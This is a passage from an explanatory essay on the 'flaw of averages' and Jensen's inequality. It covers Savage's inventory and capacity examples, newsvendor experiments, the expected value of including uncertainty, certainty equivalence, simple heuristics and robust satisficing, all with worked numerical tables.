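| 7,000 | 0 | 2,000 | $300,000 |
| Average: 5,000 | | | $133,333 |

If she budgets for average demand, she will set aside nothing for waste or urgent deliveries, but these will cost her $133,333 a month on average. No month can cost less than zero, so she has no good months to make up for the bad ones. A graph of her cost against demand is a convex V with its lowest point at 5,000. She might do better to order a different amount, but whatever she orders, she should budget for the average cost, not the cost at average demand.

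These figures resemble Savage's example. In his 2002 article, the boss of an imaginary company that sells a perishable antibiotic asks for a forecast. The product manager offers a distribution, but the boss insists on a single number, so the manager gives him the average of 5,000 units a month. In *The DNA of Supply Chains*, a chapter of the 2009 book, Savage gives the costs as $50 for each spoiled unit and $150 for each unit sent by air freight. His example has 36 months of varying demand and the shop owner's has only three possible values, but the average cost is above zero in both for the same reason.

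Savage writes that he sometimes tells his classes, falsely, that the average cost in this example is zero, and that nearly all of his university and executive students nod in agreement. This is an anecdote, and students may nod at whatever their teacher says, but it suggests that the mistake is easy to make even for people studying the subject.

### Limited capacity

Now suppose the owner makes her goods to order, so nothing is wasted, but her workshop can produce at most 5,000 units a month. She sells 3,000 units when demand is 3,000, and 5,000 units when demand is 5,000 or 7,000. Her sales average 4,333, although demand averages 5,000. The graph of sales against demand rises and then becomes flat, which makes it concave.

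A fairly small error in sales can cause a large error in profit. If she earns $60 on each unit and the workshop costs $200,000 a month to run, she will expect a profit of $100,000, but her average profit is $60,000.

In his 2000 column, Savage described a manager who expects annual demand for a new microchip to be between 50,000 and 150,000, but whose boss insists on a single number. The manager says 100,000, and the boss plans a plant with that capacity. The boss's spreadsheet shows a profit of $10 million. Lower demand would reduce the profit, but higher demand couldn't increase it, so the average profit must be below $10 million. Savage added that the manager would probably get the blame, although his forecast of average demand was correct.

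### Tasks that run side by side

Suppose two builders start work on the same day, and each independently takes 1, 2 or 3 weeks with equal probability. The job is finished when the slower builder finishes. Each builder takes 2 weeks on average, so a client might wrongly expect both to be done in 2 weeks. The table shows how long the whole job takes in each of the nine equally likely cases.

| | Second builder: 1 week | Second builder: 2 weeks | Second builder: 3 weeks |
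|---|---|---|---|
| First builder: 1 week | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| First builder: 2 weeks | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| First builder: 3 weeks | 3 | 3 | 3 |

These add up to 22 weeks, so the average is 22 ÷ 9, or 2.44 weeks. One builder finishing early helps the client only if the other does too, but a delay by either one holds up the whole job. With more builders, the average time gets even longer.

| Builders working side by side | Chance that all finish within 2 weeks | Average time until all finish |
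|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 2.00 weeks |
| 2 | 44% | 2.44 weeks |
| 3 | 30% | 2.67 weeks |
| 5 | 13% | 2.86 weeks |
| 10 | 2% | 2.98 weeks |

In Savage's version, ten programmers each expect to take six months on average and are equally likely to finish early or late. The chance that all ten finish within six months is the same as the chance of flipping ten heads in a row, which is less than one in a thousand. This differs from the planning fallacy because each programmer's estimate is right on average, yet the project is still almost certain to be late.

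If the two builders worked one after the other, the client could safely add their averages. The job would take 4 weeks on average, because a quick first builder would make up for a slow second one.

### When the average makes a plan look worse than it is

In these three cases, results are worse on average than the planner expects, but Savage's book also describes the opposite error. The Objective Standard recounts his example of a reservoir that holds a million units of natural gas. Each unit costs $9.50 to extract and sell, and the average price is $10, so the gas seems to be worth $500,000. Suppose the price will be either $7.50 or $12.50, with equal chances. At $12.50, the owner makes $3 million. At $7.50, she leaves the gas in the ground and loses nothing. The average is $1.5 million, three times the estimate based on the average price.

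The difference comes from her freedom to stop pumping. If a contract forced her to sell the gas at any price, she would lose $2 million at $7.50, and her average profit would be $500,000 after all. Buyers who allow for this choice will outbid one who values such a property using only the average gas price. The extra value depends on the owner knowing the price before she decides whether to pump.

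So the direction of the error depends on what people can do once they learn the true value. A shop owner who has already ordered her stock has to accept the loss if she ordered the wrong amount, but the owner of the gas can still avoid the bad outcome and keep the good one.

### Straight-line thinking about curves

Jensen's inequality can mislead only people who don't notice it, and many people probably don't. When Denny informally asked colleagues and students over the years, fewer than half had heard of it. Many experiments also show that people treat curved relations as straight.

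Bart de Langhe's *The Manager as an Intuitive Statistician* (2016) reviews research on how people learn to predict one number from another when they get feedback after each attempt. They learn fastest when the relation is a rising straight line. They can also learn a curve, but they seem to do it by remembering particular pairs of numbers, so they do badly with new values. Most participants were students, but in a 2007 study Farrell, Luft and Shield gave MBAs data on a firm's spending on training at its plants and the plants' performance. The MBAs knew about diminishing returns but still tended to treat the relation as a straight line.

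In the best-known example, from 2008, Richard Larrick and Jack Soll asked 77 students to rank five changes of car by how much petrol each would save over 10,000 miles. Going from 34 to 50 miles per gallon got the best average rank, although it saves only 94 gallons, compared with 198 for going from 18 to 28. Sixty per cent of the students ranked all five changes by the difference in miles per gallon, and 1% ranked them by the petrol saved.

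Larrick and Soll also described a town with 100 cars that did 15 miles per gallon and 100 that did 34. The town could improve the inefficient cars to 19 or the efficient ones to 44. Improving the inefficient cars would save about twice as much petrol, but only 25% of people chose it. Among people who were also told how many gallons each car used per 100 miles, 64% did. Petrol use is proportional to gallons per 100 miles, so these people could compare the savings by subtracting.

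These experiments involved no uncertainty, since the cars' efficiency was fixed and known. They show that people overlook curvature, but the flaw of averages also requires replacing an uncertain quantity with its average.

Gamliel and Peer (2015), in *Consumers' Overestimation of Average Fuel-Efficiency*, asked 103 people for the overall efficiency of a car that did half its driving in the city and half on highways. The right answer was 26 miles per gallon, but 71% gave 27, the simple average of the city and highway figures, and only 14% were right. Another 484 people chose between pairs of cars. In one pair, Car A did 11 miles per gallon in the city and 24 on highways, and Car B did 14 and 19. Car A has the higher simple average, 17.5 to 16.5. But over 528 miles, half of each kind, it uses 35 gallons and Car B about 33, because Car A burns so much in the city. In about 70% of cases, people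 chose the less efficient car.

This is the error that Jensen's inequality describes, although the shares of city and highway driving were known. The arithmetic would be the same for a driver who doesn't know which kind of trip comes next, so people probably make the same mistake about uncertain quantities. They might be more careful when they know that something could go wrong, or less careful because uncertainty makes it harder to consider every case, as in the experiments with imaginary companies described earlier.

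Managers often face curves of this kind. De Langhe notes that customers stay for 1.25 years on average if 20% renew each year, for 2.5 years if 60% do, and for 5 years if 80% do. Suppose a manager thinks the renewal rate is equally likely to be 60% or 80%. Customers will stay for an average of 3.75 years, but if she uses the average rate of 70%, she will expect them to stay for only 3.33 years.

Separate evidence supports the weak form. People are good at estimating the average of a set of numbers, but they make little use of the spread. In studies that de Langhe reviews, shoppers who compared products by user ratings gave a lot of weight to the average rating, and little or none to how much the ratings varied or how many there were.

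### An experiment with random growth

In *Hidden skewness*, Ensthaler, Nottmeyer and colleagues (2016) told participants about an asset worth 10,000 that was equally likely to rise by 70% or fall by 60% in each of 12 periods. Participants bet on which of five ranges would contain its final value and won €20 if they were right.

The asset rises by an average of 5% a period, so its average final value is about 18,000. But a rise of 70% followed by a fall of 60% leaves 68% of the money, and most paths include about as many falls as rises, so the median final value is 989. A few very lucky paths raise the average far above what most owners would get.

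The most popular bet, chosen by 43% of participants, was that the asset would end between 12,800 and 19,200. Only 6% bet on the lowest range, up to 6,400, although the asset had an 80% chance of ending there. Participants' bets had an average expected payoff of €2, compared with €16 for the best bet.

In the main experiments, Ensthaler and colleagues varied the spread of an asset's possible growth rates but kept the average the same. When an asset started at 100 and either rose by 70% or fell by 60% each period, 87% of participants overestimated its most likely final value, which was about 10. Half of them put it above 120. When the asset rose by either 7.5% or 2.5%, participants made no clear error. Evidently, they had trouble with the uncertainty and not just with compound growth.

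Experience helped only slowly. Another 68 students made choices about the volatile asset over five rounds and saw a simulated result after each, but 86% still overestimated the median in the last round. Students did much better when the researchers first gave them the possible values after two periods, which suggests that they had trouble with the calculation and weren't simply hoping for a lucky result.

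Ensthaler and colleagues suggest that the results arise because people add percentages they should multiply. Someone who adds twelve average gains of 5% will expect a gain of 60%, with results spread evenly on either side. The experiment shows that people mistake an average for a typical result, which is closer to the weak form than the strong form. It doesn't show what they would do with a calculation like the shop owner's.

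Savage's 2000 column applied a similar point to pensions. He used past returns on American shares to simulate a fund of $200,000 from which a retired person withdraws $32,000 a year. Starting in 1974, the fund lasted the full 20 years. Starting in 1975, it ran out after 13, although the two periods shared 19 of their 20 years and both had an average return of 15.4%. With a steady 15.4% return and withdrawals at the end of each year, the money would have lasted 20 years. Bad years do more damage when they come early, because the withdrawals then use up money that could have grown when prices recovered. Savage warned that these simulations were not a rigorous study.

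### Are plans based on averages wrong on average?

Savage wrote in 2000 that plans which assume average conditions are "usually wrong", and in 2002 that they "usually go wrong". He later said that they are wrong on average, which is a different claim. Suppose the shop owner's demand is exactly 5,000 in nine months out of ten, and equally likely to be 3,000 or 7,000 in the tenth. Her budget of zero for waste and urgent deliveries is usually right, but it is wrong on average, because these costs average $20,000 a month.

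Savage has a stake in the flaw seeming common and costly, because he leads ProbabilityManagement.org, an organisation that promotes a remedy for it. Its page *Flaw of Averages Trilogy* recommends "probability management", which means storing uncertainties as data that people can check and use in calculations. The Objective Standard notes that Savage developed some of the software that his book recommends. *Support the MAJIC Movement*, a 2025 campaign on the same site, presents the slogan as a plain-language version of Jensen's inequality and states no exceptions. In *The Flaw of Averages Trifecta*, Savage (2026) wrote that Jensen's inequality "means that everything is Behind Schedule, Beyond Budget, and Below Projection!"

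This is a reason to be careful with the broader claims, though it doesn't affect the mathematics. Savage says the flaw must cost the economy a great deal but gives no estimate. His claim that everything turns out worse than planned conflicts with his example of the gas, which is worth more than planned.

The slogan is false for any result that is a straight-line function of the uncertain quantities, as Savage says in *The Flaw of Extremes*, another chapter of the 2009 book. If ten divisions of a company each need $1 million on average, the chief executive can add these averages to get the correct average for the company, $10 million. Using averages also gives the correct average for a wage bill at a fixed hourly rate, or for the total length of tasks done one after another.

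A curve or corner also causes no error if the uncertain quantity never reaches it. If the owner's workshop could make 7,000 units a month, she would always meet demand, and her sales would average 5,000, as she planned.

Multiplying two averages is safe if the quantities are unrelated. Suppose a product's price will be $8 or $12 and its sales 4,000 or 6,000 units, each equally likely. If price and sales are independent, revenue averages $50,000, which is the average price times the average sales. But if sales are always 4,000 at the high price and 6,000 at the low one, revenue is $48,000 either way. If strong demand raises both together, revenue averages $52,000.

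These exceptions apply only to true averages. People often plan with the most likely value instead, which can be wrong even when they are only adding. Suppose each of ten repairs will most likely cost $3,000, but the average is $4,700 because some turn out to be much more expensive. Someone who adds the ten most likely costs will budget $30,000 for repairs that cost $47,000 on average.

### When uncertainties cancel out

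A total that is right on average can still be far off in a particular year, so the weak form still matters. But the risk is often smaller than it looks. In Savage's example, each of ten divisions is 95% sure that it will need between $800,000 and $1.2 million, and their needs are independent. Some will need more than average and others less, so the differences partly offset each other. If the uncertainties follow a bell curve, the company can be 95% sure of needing between about $9.4 million and $10.6 million. That is about 6% either side of the average, compared with 20% for a single division.

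Divisions that don't take this into account can waste a lot of money. If each of the ten divisions asks for an amount that it is 90% sure will be enough, it will ask for about $1.13 million, for a total of $11.3 million. The company needs only about $10.4 million to be 90% sure of having enough for all ten together.

This works because the divisions' needs are independent. If a rise in wages or fuel prices would affect all of them, their errors will tend to go in the same direction. The table shows the 95% range for how far the company's total might be from its average, for different numbers of divisions.

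| Divisions | If their needs are independent | If each pair has a correlation of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±20% | ±20% |
| 10 | ±6.3% | ±12.2% |
| 100 | ±2.0% | ±11.1% |
| 1,000 | ±0.6% | ±11.0% |

As a company adds divisions, the uncertainty almost disappears if the divisions are independent, but it never falls much below 11% if they are even moderately correlated.

People seem to find these effects confusing. Holding more shares chosen at random leaves the average return unchanged and reduces the variation, provided that the shares don't all rise and fall together. But De Langhe describes research in which many people, especially those who knew more about finance, believed that a portfolio of many shares has a higher average return than one of few. Others, who tended to know less, thought the larger portfolio's returns would vary more.

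Cancelling out can also reduce the strong form of the flaw, but only if a surplus in one place can make up for a shortage in another. Suppose that a chain has 100 shops, each with its own stock of 5,000 units and demand of 3,000, 5,000 or 7,000, all equally likely. Each shop sells 4,333 units on average, so the chain sells about 433,000, although demand averages 500,000, because units left over in one shop can't be sold in another. If all the shops draw on one warehouse with 500,000 units, and their demand is independent, the chain will sell about 493,000 on average. But if a recession or a fashion moves demand in every shop together, the shops will have surpluses or shortages at the same time, and the warehouse will sell no more than the separate shops would have.

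## When leaving uncertainty out is costly, harmless or helpful

A wrong forecast can still lead to the right decision. Suppose the shop owner with perishable goods loses $100 on every unit left over and $100 on every unit she is short. If she orders 5,000 units, the average demand, and budgets for no losses, her losses will exceed her budget by an average of $133,333 a month. But her order is still right, because no other order would cost her less on average. If a shortage costs her $150 a unit and a leftover $50, as in the earlier example, the same order is too small.

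### What a point estimate costs

People find it easy to admit how little they know, Morgan and Henrion (1990) remark in *The Value of Knowing How Little You Know*, but harder to keep it in mind when they make a practical decision. Max Henrion had proposed a way to measure what this costs in his 1982 doctoral thesis. The expected value of including uncertainty (EVIU) is how much better, on average, a decision is when it uses the whole distribution instead of a point estimate:

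EVIU = E[U(d_all, X)] − E[U(d_point, X)]

Here X is the uncertain quantity, U is the utility of a decision for a given value of X, and E means the average over all the values X might take. d_point is the best decision for someone who treats the point estimate as certain, and d_all is the decision with the highest average utility. The EVIU is never negative, because no decision has a higher average utility than d_all. If we measure costs instead of utilities, we reverse the subtraction.

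In *Catching a plane example and EVIU*, Henrion describes a traveller deciding when to leave home for a flight. If she assumes each part of the journey will take its median time, she will leave 80 minutes before departure and have about a 50% chance of missing the plane. If she allows for the uncertainty, she should leave about 110 minutes before departure.

Another version of the example has a longer journey and enough detail to check the arithmetic. The drive has a median of 60 minutes and about a two-in-three chance of taking between 46 and 78. The walk from the car park has a median of 10 minutes. The latest time the traveller can reach the gate is also uncertain, between 20 and 40 minutes before departure and most likely 30. The three times are independent. Missing the flight is equivalent to losing 412 minutes on average. Her total loss is the number of minutes between leaving home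 and departure, plus the loss from missing the flight if she misses it.

The three middle values add up to 100 minutes, so if she ignores the uncertainty, she will leave exactly 100 minutes ahead and expect to catch her flight.

| Leaves home before departure | Chance of missing the flight | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| 100 minutes | 51% | 311 minutes |
| 120 minutes | 15% | 181 minutes |
| 140 minutes | 3% | 152 minutes |
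| 160 minutes | 0.5% | 162 minutes |
| 180 minutes | Under 0.1% | 180 minutes |

The best time to leave is about 140 minutes ahead, so the EVIU is 311 − 152, or about 159 minutes. (Simulations of random journeys give slightly different figures. One gives costs of 313.7 and 151 minutes, and so an EVIU of 162.7.)

The EVIU is so large because being late is much worse than being early. A traveller who leaves 40 minutes too early loses 28 minutes on average, compared with 159 if she leaves 40 minutes too late. If she plans to leave 100 minutes ahead, leaving one minute earlier cuts her chance of missing the flight by about 2.4 percentage points, which saves her 10 minutes on average. At 140 minutes, leaving one minute earlier saves her only about as much time as she gives up, so she has no reason to do it.

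The EVIU also depends on which point estimate a person would otherwise use. The average journey takes slightly longer than 100 minutes, because a drive can exceed that time by more than it can fall short of it. A traveller who planned around the average would leave about 102 minutes ahead, with an average loss of 289 minutes, and her EVIU would be 137 minutes.

### Allowing for uncertainty and removing it

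The decision analyst Ronald Howard proposed a related measure in 1966, the expected value of perfect information. This is how much better off a person would be, on average, if she learned the true value of the uncertain quantity before deciding. A traveller who knew exactly how long each journey would take could always leave just in time, and would lose 102 minutes on average. That is about 50 minutes less than her average loss if she always left 140 minutes ahead.

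She therefore gains three times as much by allowing for the uncertainty as she could then gain by removing it. A traveller who currently plans around her best guess can get most of the benefit of a perfect traffic forecast without any new information, by using her rough idea of how much journeys vary.

### How much to stock

The shop owner can work out her best order by asking whether each extra unit is worth having. If a customer wants it, she avoids the cost of a shortage. If nobody does, she pays the cost of a leftover. The extra unit is worth ordering if

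P(demand is above the current order) × shortage cost > P(demand is at or below it) × leftover cost

These two probabilities add up to 1, so she should keep adding units until

P(demand is at or below the order) ≥ shortage cost ÷ (shortage cost + leftover cost)

With costs of $150 and $50, the right-hand side is 150 ÷ (150 + 50), or 75%. If demand is equally likely to be 3,000, 5,000 or 7,000 units, an order of 5,000 has only a two-thirds chance of covering it, so she should order 7,000.

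| Order | Cost if demand is 3,000 | Cost if demand is 5,000 | Cost if demand is 7,000 | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | $0 | $300,000 | $600,000 | $300,000 |
| 5,000 | $100,000 | $0 | $300,000 | $133,333 |
| 7,000 | $200,000 | $100,000 | $0 | $100,000 |

Her EVIU is $33,333 a month. Perfect information would be worth another $100,000 because it would eliminate shortages and leftovers. Unlike the traveller, she would gain more from a perfect forecast than from accounting for uncertainty.

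If demand could only be 4,900, 5,000 or 5,100 units, her EVIU would be just $1,667. But wide uncertainty does not guarantee a large EVIU. With the original three levels of demand, she should order 5,000 as long as neither cost is more than twice the other. If a shortage cost $90 and a leftover $50, her EVIU would be zero. According to a talk summary in RISK-ACADEMY's *Why consider uncertainty?*, Henrion similarly stresses that the EVIU depends on the structure of the decision and the cost of errors, as well as how uncertain the person is.

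### Orders that stay too close to the average

Researchers call the shop owner's problem the newsvendor problem, after a seller who must decide how many newspapers to buy before she knows how many she will sell. In *Decision Bias in the Newsvendor Problem with a Known Demand Distribution*, Schweitzer and Cachon (2000) gave it to 34 MBA students, who each placed 30 orders for imaginary "wodgets". The students knew that demand was equally likely to be any number from 1 to 300. Each wodget sold for 12 francs, and unsold ones were worthless.

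In half of the rounds a wodget cost 3 francs, so each missed sale lost 9 francs of profit and each leftover lost 3. The stocking rule gives 9 ÷ 12, or 75%, so the best order was 225, but the students ordered 177 on average. In the other rounds a wodget cost 9 francs, so the best order was 75, but they ordered 134 on average.

Someone who ignored the uncertainty would have ordered 150 wodgets, the average demand, whatever they cost. On average, the students moved only about a third of the way from 150 to the best order when wodgets were cheap, and about a fifth of the way when they were expensive. Ordering those average amounts would lose 5% of the best possible expected profit on cheap wodgets and 61% on expensive ones, where the best possible profit was much smaller.

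Ordinary preferences don't easily explain this pattern. People who dislike risk or waste should order too little of both products, and people who hate to run out should order too much of both. Prospect theory could explain it only if the students might lose money. Schweitzer and Cachon ran a second experiment in which some students faced demand of 901 to 1,200 and could not make a loss. They still ordered too little of the more profitable product (1,093 instead of 1,125) and too much of the other (1,022 instead of 975). All 44 students in this experiment had studied the newsvendor problem the year before.

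Schweitzer and Cachon thought two explanations fitted both experiments. The students may have anchored on average demand and adjusted too little, or they may have disliked seeing a large gap between what they ordered and what customers wanted.

The result is reliable. *Replication Report for "Decision Bias in the Newsvendor Problem"* (Davis and Flicker, 2023) describes a preregistered replication with 40 students at each of two universities. Average orders were 196 and 131 at one, and 178 and 135 at the other. In an earlier study that it cites, professional purchasing managers made the same mistake. *A Meta‐Analysis of Newsvendor Experiments* (Zhang and Siemsen, 2019) found that the pull toward average demand was very stable across 24 papers. Whether it was stronger for high-profit or low-profit products depended on the experiment's design.

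Its cause is less certain. *Newsvendor "Pull-to-Center" Effect* (Bostian, Holt and Smith, 2008) suggests that people focus too much on the latest result. If the best order is 75, demand will exceed it about three times in four, so someone who adjusts her order toward the latest demand will usually raise it. If the best order is 225, she will usually lower it. This fits some of Schweitzer and Cachon's data. Their students repeated their previous order 64% of the time, but when they changed it, they moved toward the latest demand more than twice as often as away from it.

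Random mistakes could also play a part. Someone who should order 75 out of a possible 300 has more room to err upward than downward, so her mistakes will raise her average order. In *Bounded Rationality in Newsvendor Models*, Su (2008) found that a model with random errors of judgment was consistent with some of the experimental results. But Rudi and Drake note that Kremer and colleagues (2010) found evidence that random error isn't the only cause.

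Ordinary experience did not seem to help. Schweitzer and Cachon's students did no better in later rounds, and in another study the error persisted over 100 rounds. But *Experience Minimizes the Pull-to-Center Effect in Newsvendor Decisions* (Brokesova, Deck and Peliova, 2025) reports that the error shrank greatly or disappeared when people got much faster feedback. Participants chose a stock level and saw a new result every few seconds, for hundreds of results in all. Seeing many results of the same order helped more than being able to try many different orders. In Culverhouse College of Business' *Why We Get Inventory Wrong and How to Get It Right*, Cary Deck explains that people's behavior depends on the experience and feedback they have had. With slower feedback, one lucky month can make a bad order look good.

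A shop owner who orders monthly would need decades to see as many results, and demand would change in the meantime. She could practise on a simulation or use the stocking rule. Schweitzer and Cachon cite a 1996 study in which Fisher and Raman applied a method of this kind to a fashion manufacturer. The method raised profits by about 60% compared with the decisions of the managers, who had consistently ordered too little. Some of the gain may come from better forecasts, so it is not a pure measure of the EVIU.

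### When one number is enough

A single number can lead to the best decision if it is the right number for the costs of being wrong. Suppose again that demand has a 45% chance of being 3,000 units, a 25% chance of being 5,000 and a 30% chance of being 7,000. The table gives the best order quantity for different costs.

| Cost of an error | Best order | What this number is |
|---|---|---|
| The same for every error, however small | 3,000 | The most likely value |
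| Proportional to the square of the error | 4,700 | The average |
| Proportional to the error, in either direction | 5,000 | The median |
| Three times as much per unit short as per unit left over | 7,000 | The level that covers demand at least 75% of the time |

The case of squared errors is important in theory because it makes the average the best choice for any distribution. Let m be the average of X, and d the number someone chooses. Her error is X − d, which equals (X − m) + (m − d), so

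(X − d)² = (X − m)² + 2(X − m)(m − d) + (m − d)²

The average of X − m is zero, so the middle term disappears when we take the average of each side:

average squared error = variance of X + (m − d)²

Her choice doesn't affect the variance. The other term is smallest, at zero, when d = m. Someone who plans with the average therefore makes the best decision without knowing anything else about the distribution, and her EVIU is zero.

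The same reasoning extends to some repeated decisions. Suppose an engineer wants to keep a reservoir at a target level, and the penalty for missing it is the square of the gap. Next week's level is this week's level, plus an uncertain inflow, minus the water she releases. She should release the amount that would hit the target if the inflow were average, however much the inflow varies. Control theorists call this certainty equivalence. It holds in linear-quadratic control, where the next state is a linear function of the current state and the action, plus random disturbances, and the penalty is quadratic.

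It fails if the engineer is unsure how strongly her own action will affect the reservoir. Suppose the level will be 10 centimetres too high after an average inflow, and each centimetre she tries to release lowers it by either 0.5 or 1.5 centimetres, with equal chances. If she sets the valve to r, her average squared error, apart from the variation in the inflow, is

½(10 − 0.5r)² + ½(10 − 1.5r)² = (10 − r)² + 0.25r²

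This is smallest when r is 8, so she should do less than she would if she knew the valve worked exactly as marked. Certainty equivalence also fails if a flood is worse than a shortage of the same size, as it often is.

Leaving uncertainty out is also harmless when every plausible value points to the same choice. If a $3,000 boiler will save its owner between $5,000 and $9,000 over its life, he should buy it, and he doesn't need to know how likely each amount is. One way to decide whether a careful analysis is worthwhile is to find the value at which the choice would change. If that value is far outside the plausible range, the analysis would have little effect on the decision. Even an analysis that would change the decision is worthwhile only if the gain justifies the time and money it takes.

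### The case for simple rules

The EVIU can't be negative if the distribution is right, but a person with the wrong distribution may do worse than someone who ignored uncertainty. Suppose each leftover unit costs the shop owner $50, and she orders 7,000 units a month because she thinks demand is very uncertain. If demand is always 5,000, she will waste $100,000 a month, while a competitor who ignores uncertainty and orders 5,000 will waste nothing.

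Mousavi and Gigerenzer (2014), in *Risk, uncertainty, and heuristics*, argue that people in business seldom know the right probability distribution. Building on Knight's distinction between measurable risk and unmeasurable uncertainty, they add that people may not even know all the options or possible results. Gigerenzer, one of the critics in the Linda dispute, believes that simple rules are often the best tools for such cases. He and his colleagues call these rules fast and frugal heuristics because they are quick and use little information.

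One such rule classifies a customer as inactive if she has bought nothing for nine months. In 2008 Wübben and Wangenheim found that it did at least as well as a statistical model that used more information about each customer. Another rule, take-the-best, compares two options on the most reliable clue and chooses the one that does better. If they tie, it moves to the next clue. A third, tallying, counts the points in favour of each option and gives them all the same weight.

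Many psychologists explain such shortcuts as a trade-off in which people accept less accuracy to save effort. Mousavi and Gigerenzer say that this is true when the risks are known, but that under uncertainty a simple rule can be more accurate as well as easier. Their explanation uses an idea from machine learning, which divides the average squared error of a prediction into three parts:

average squared error = bias² + variance + noise

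Bias is how far a method's predictions are from the truth on average. Variance is how much they change with the particular data used. Noise is the part of the outcome that no method can predict. A flexible method has little bias but high variance, because it can fit accidents in a small sample as if they were real patterns. A rigid rule is less affected by such accidents, though it has more bias.

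Suppose a retail chain wants to estimate the long-run average sales of a new shop. Across the chain's shops, long-run average sales have a mean of 5,000 units a month and a standard deviation of 500. Sales in any one shop vary from month to month with a standard deviation of 2,000. One manager always estimates 5,000, while a second uses only the new shop's sales so far. The table shows the typical size of the errors (the square root of the average squared error) for these two managers and a third.

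| Months of sales | Always 5,000 | The shop's own average | A weighted combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 2,000 | 485 |
| 4 | 500 | 1,000 | 447 |
| 16 | 500 | 500 | 354 |
| 36 | 500 | 333 | 277 |

For more than a year, the manager who ignores the shop's sales makes smaller errors than the one who relies on them. So ignoring information can improve a prediction, as Mousavi and Gigerenzer say.

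But the third manager does better than both. As with the earlier formula for moderate predictions, she moves only part of the way from 5,000 to the shop's own average (a fifth of the way after four months, for example). The simple rule works better than relying too heavily on a small sample, but worse than giving that sample its proper weight.

A supporter of simple rules can answer that the third manager needs to know how much shops differ and how much their sales vary. With only one or two shops, she would have to guess both figures, and a bad guess could make her estimates worse than always saying 5,000. The case for a simple rule is therefore stronger when there is little relevant experience to use, and weak for a chain with hundreds of shops.

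### Dividing money equally

Perhaps the best-known simple rule is to divide money equally among the available investments. In the standard alternative, mean-variance optimization, an investor looks for the mix with the best balance between average return and variance. For 25 investments, she has to estimate 25 average returns, 25 variances and 300 correlations. Errors in these 350 numbers can lead her to put far too much money into whatever has recently done well.

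Mousavi and Gigerenzer report that DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal found in 2009 that equal division did better than mean-variance optimization and other methods under certain conditions. They say it should work best when there are many investments, little past data and much uncertainty about the future. Equal division has no variance in the sense used above, because it doesn't estimate anything from the data.

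These conditions make the claim testable, but they also limit it. An investor with only a few options and a long, stable record may do better by using that record. Equal division also requires her to decide what counts as an option. It will put 83% of her money in shares if her pension plan offers five share funds and one bond fund, but only 17% if the plan offers one share fund and five bond funds. The rule gives her no way to judge which list is better, so following it leaves an important part of the decision to whoever wrote the list.

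Other simple rules also depend on their setting. When American and German students judged whether Detroit or Milwaukee was larger, 60% of the Americans and 90% of the Germans correctly said Detroit. Most of the Germans had never heard of Milwaukee, so they chose the name they knew. This works for judging size because larger cities tend to be better known, but it would be a poor way to choose the safer of two cities. Mousavi and Gigerenzer accept that no rule is best everywhere. But people then need to know which rule suits their situation, and in an unfamiliar one they may know too little to tell.

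### Aiming for a result that is good enough

In *What Makes a Good Decision?*, Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso (2010) propose a different response to unknown probabilities, called robust satisficing. "Satisficing" is Herbert Simon's word for accepting an option that is good enough. Simon thought people had to do this because they lack the time and mental capacity to find the best option. Schwartz and colleagues think it can be right even for someone with unlimited capacity, because the information needed to calculate expected utility may not exist.

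Schwartz and colleagues' main example is a student choosing a college. She could score each college on everything that matters to her, weight the scores and add them up. But she is guessing how good each department is and what she will care about in three years, and she can't predict whether she will get on with her roommate. They advise her to decide what result would satisfy her, then ask how wrong her estimates could be before each college would fail to provide it. This margin for error is the college's robustness, and they advise her to choose the most robust college.

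A saver who wants $1 million when she retires could use the method to compare two funds. She has estimated what each fund will be worth, and how much lower that value will be for each percentage point she has overestimated the fund's yearly growth.

| | Estimated value | Fall for each point of error | Error it can withstand if she needs $1 million | Error it can withstand if she needs $1.2 million |
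|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fund A | $1.5 million | $250,000 | 2 points | 1.2 points |
| Fund B | $1.3 million | $100,000 | 3 points | 1 point |

If she needs $1 million, she should choose Fund B even though Fund A has the higher estimate, because Fund B will still reach $1 million if her estimate is wrong by up to 3 points. If she needs $1.2 million, she should choose Fund A.

This differs from the minimax rule, which recommends the option whose worst result is least bad. Schwartz and colleagues point out that people can't always say what the worst result would be. The saver wants the fund that will give her enough in the widest range of cases, rather than protection against the worst case, in which both funds might fail.

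They also think robustness can help when someone has several very good options. They cite the "principle of the flat maximum", the idea that the likely results of many choices are effectively equivalent. The student may be unable to tell which of several excellent colleges would be best for her, so further scoring is a waste of time. But those colleges could still differ in how well they would suit her if her plans changed.

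One objection is that this method implicitly relies on probabilities. Schwartz and colleagues answer with an example. Suppose Brown has three biologists in the student's field and Swarthmore has one. She would still have someone to study with if two left Brown, but nobody if one left Swarthmore. She can therefore see that Brown is the more robust choice without estimating the chance that anyone will leave.

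This is a good answer only if the biologists at the two colleges are about equally likely to leave. If all three at Brown are about to retire and the one at Swarthmore has just arrived, Swarthmore is the safer choice even though it can withstand fewer departures. Similarly, the saver should not prefer Fund B if an error of 3 points is more likely for Fund B than an error of 2 points is for Fund A. She needs some idea of which errors are more likely, though not exact probabilities. Schwartz and colleagues write that greater robustness makes a satisfactory result more probable "under specifiable conditions". When those conditions don't hold, she seems to have little reason to want robustness.

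Defenders of expected utility could also say that their theory already covers a person who only needs to reach a target. If the saver values all amounts of $1 million or more equally, and all smaller amounts equally little, the option with the highest expected utility is the one most likely to reach $1 million. But most savers would rather end up with $990,000 than $400,000, and a method that treats both as failures could lead them to take too much risk.

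### Ignoring uncertainty or ignoring information

Simple rules ignore a lot of information, but many still allow for uncertainty. Splitting money equally between investments, for example, ignores how they differ but hedges against being wrong about them. Someone who treated her best estimates as certain would instead put all her money into the investment with the highest estimated return. Suppose she can choose between two investments, each equally likely to gain 30% or lose 10%, independently of the other. If she puts everything into one, she has a 50% chance of losing money. If she splits it equally, the chance falls to 25%, and her average gain is still 10%.

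The gaze heuristic, another of Mousavi and Gigerenzer's examples, lets people deal with uncertainty by correcting errors as they appear. A baseball player can catch a high ball without calculating where it will land if he fixes his eyes on it, starts running and adjusts his speed so that the angle of his gaze stays constant. He ignores the wind and the spin of the ball, but if a gust moves the ball, the angle will change and he will adjust. This works because he gets new information all the way to the catch. The traveller on her way to the airport has less room to correct, because if the traffic is bad she can drive a little faster but it's too late to leave home earlier.

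The nine-month rule for customers is different because it turns an uncertain judgment into a definite one. Suppose 20% of the customers it classifies as inactive would buy again if they received a catalogue, and each sale earns $10. Each catalogue sent to this group would then bring in $2 on average. If a catalogue costs $3, the company loses nothing by treating the whole group as gone. If it costs $1, the company gives up an average of $1 for every customer it drops, even though the rule is right for 80% of them.

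## Showing people a range or a probability instead of one number
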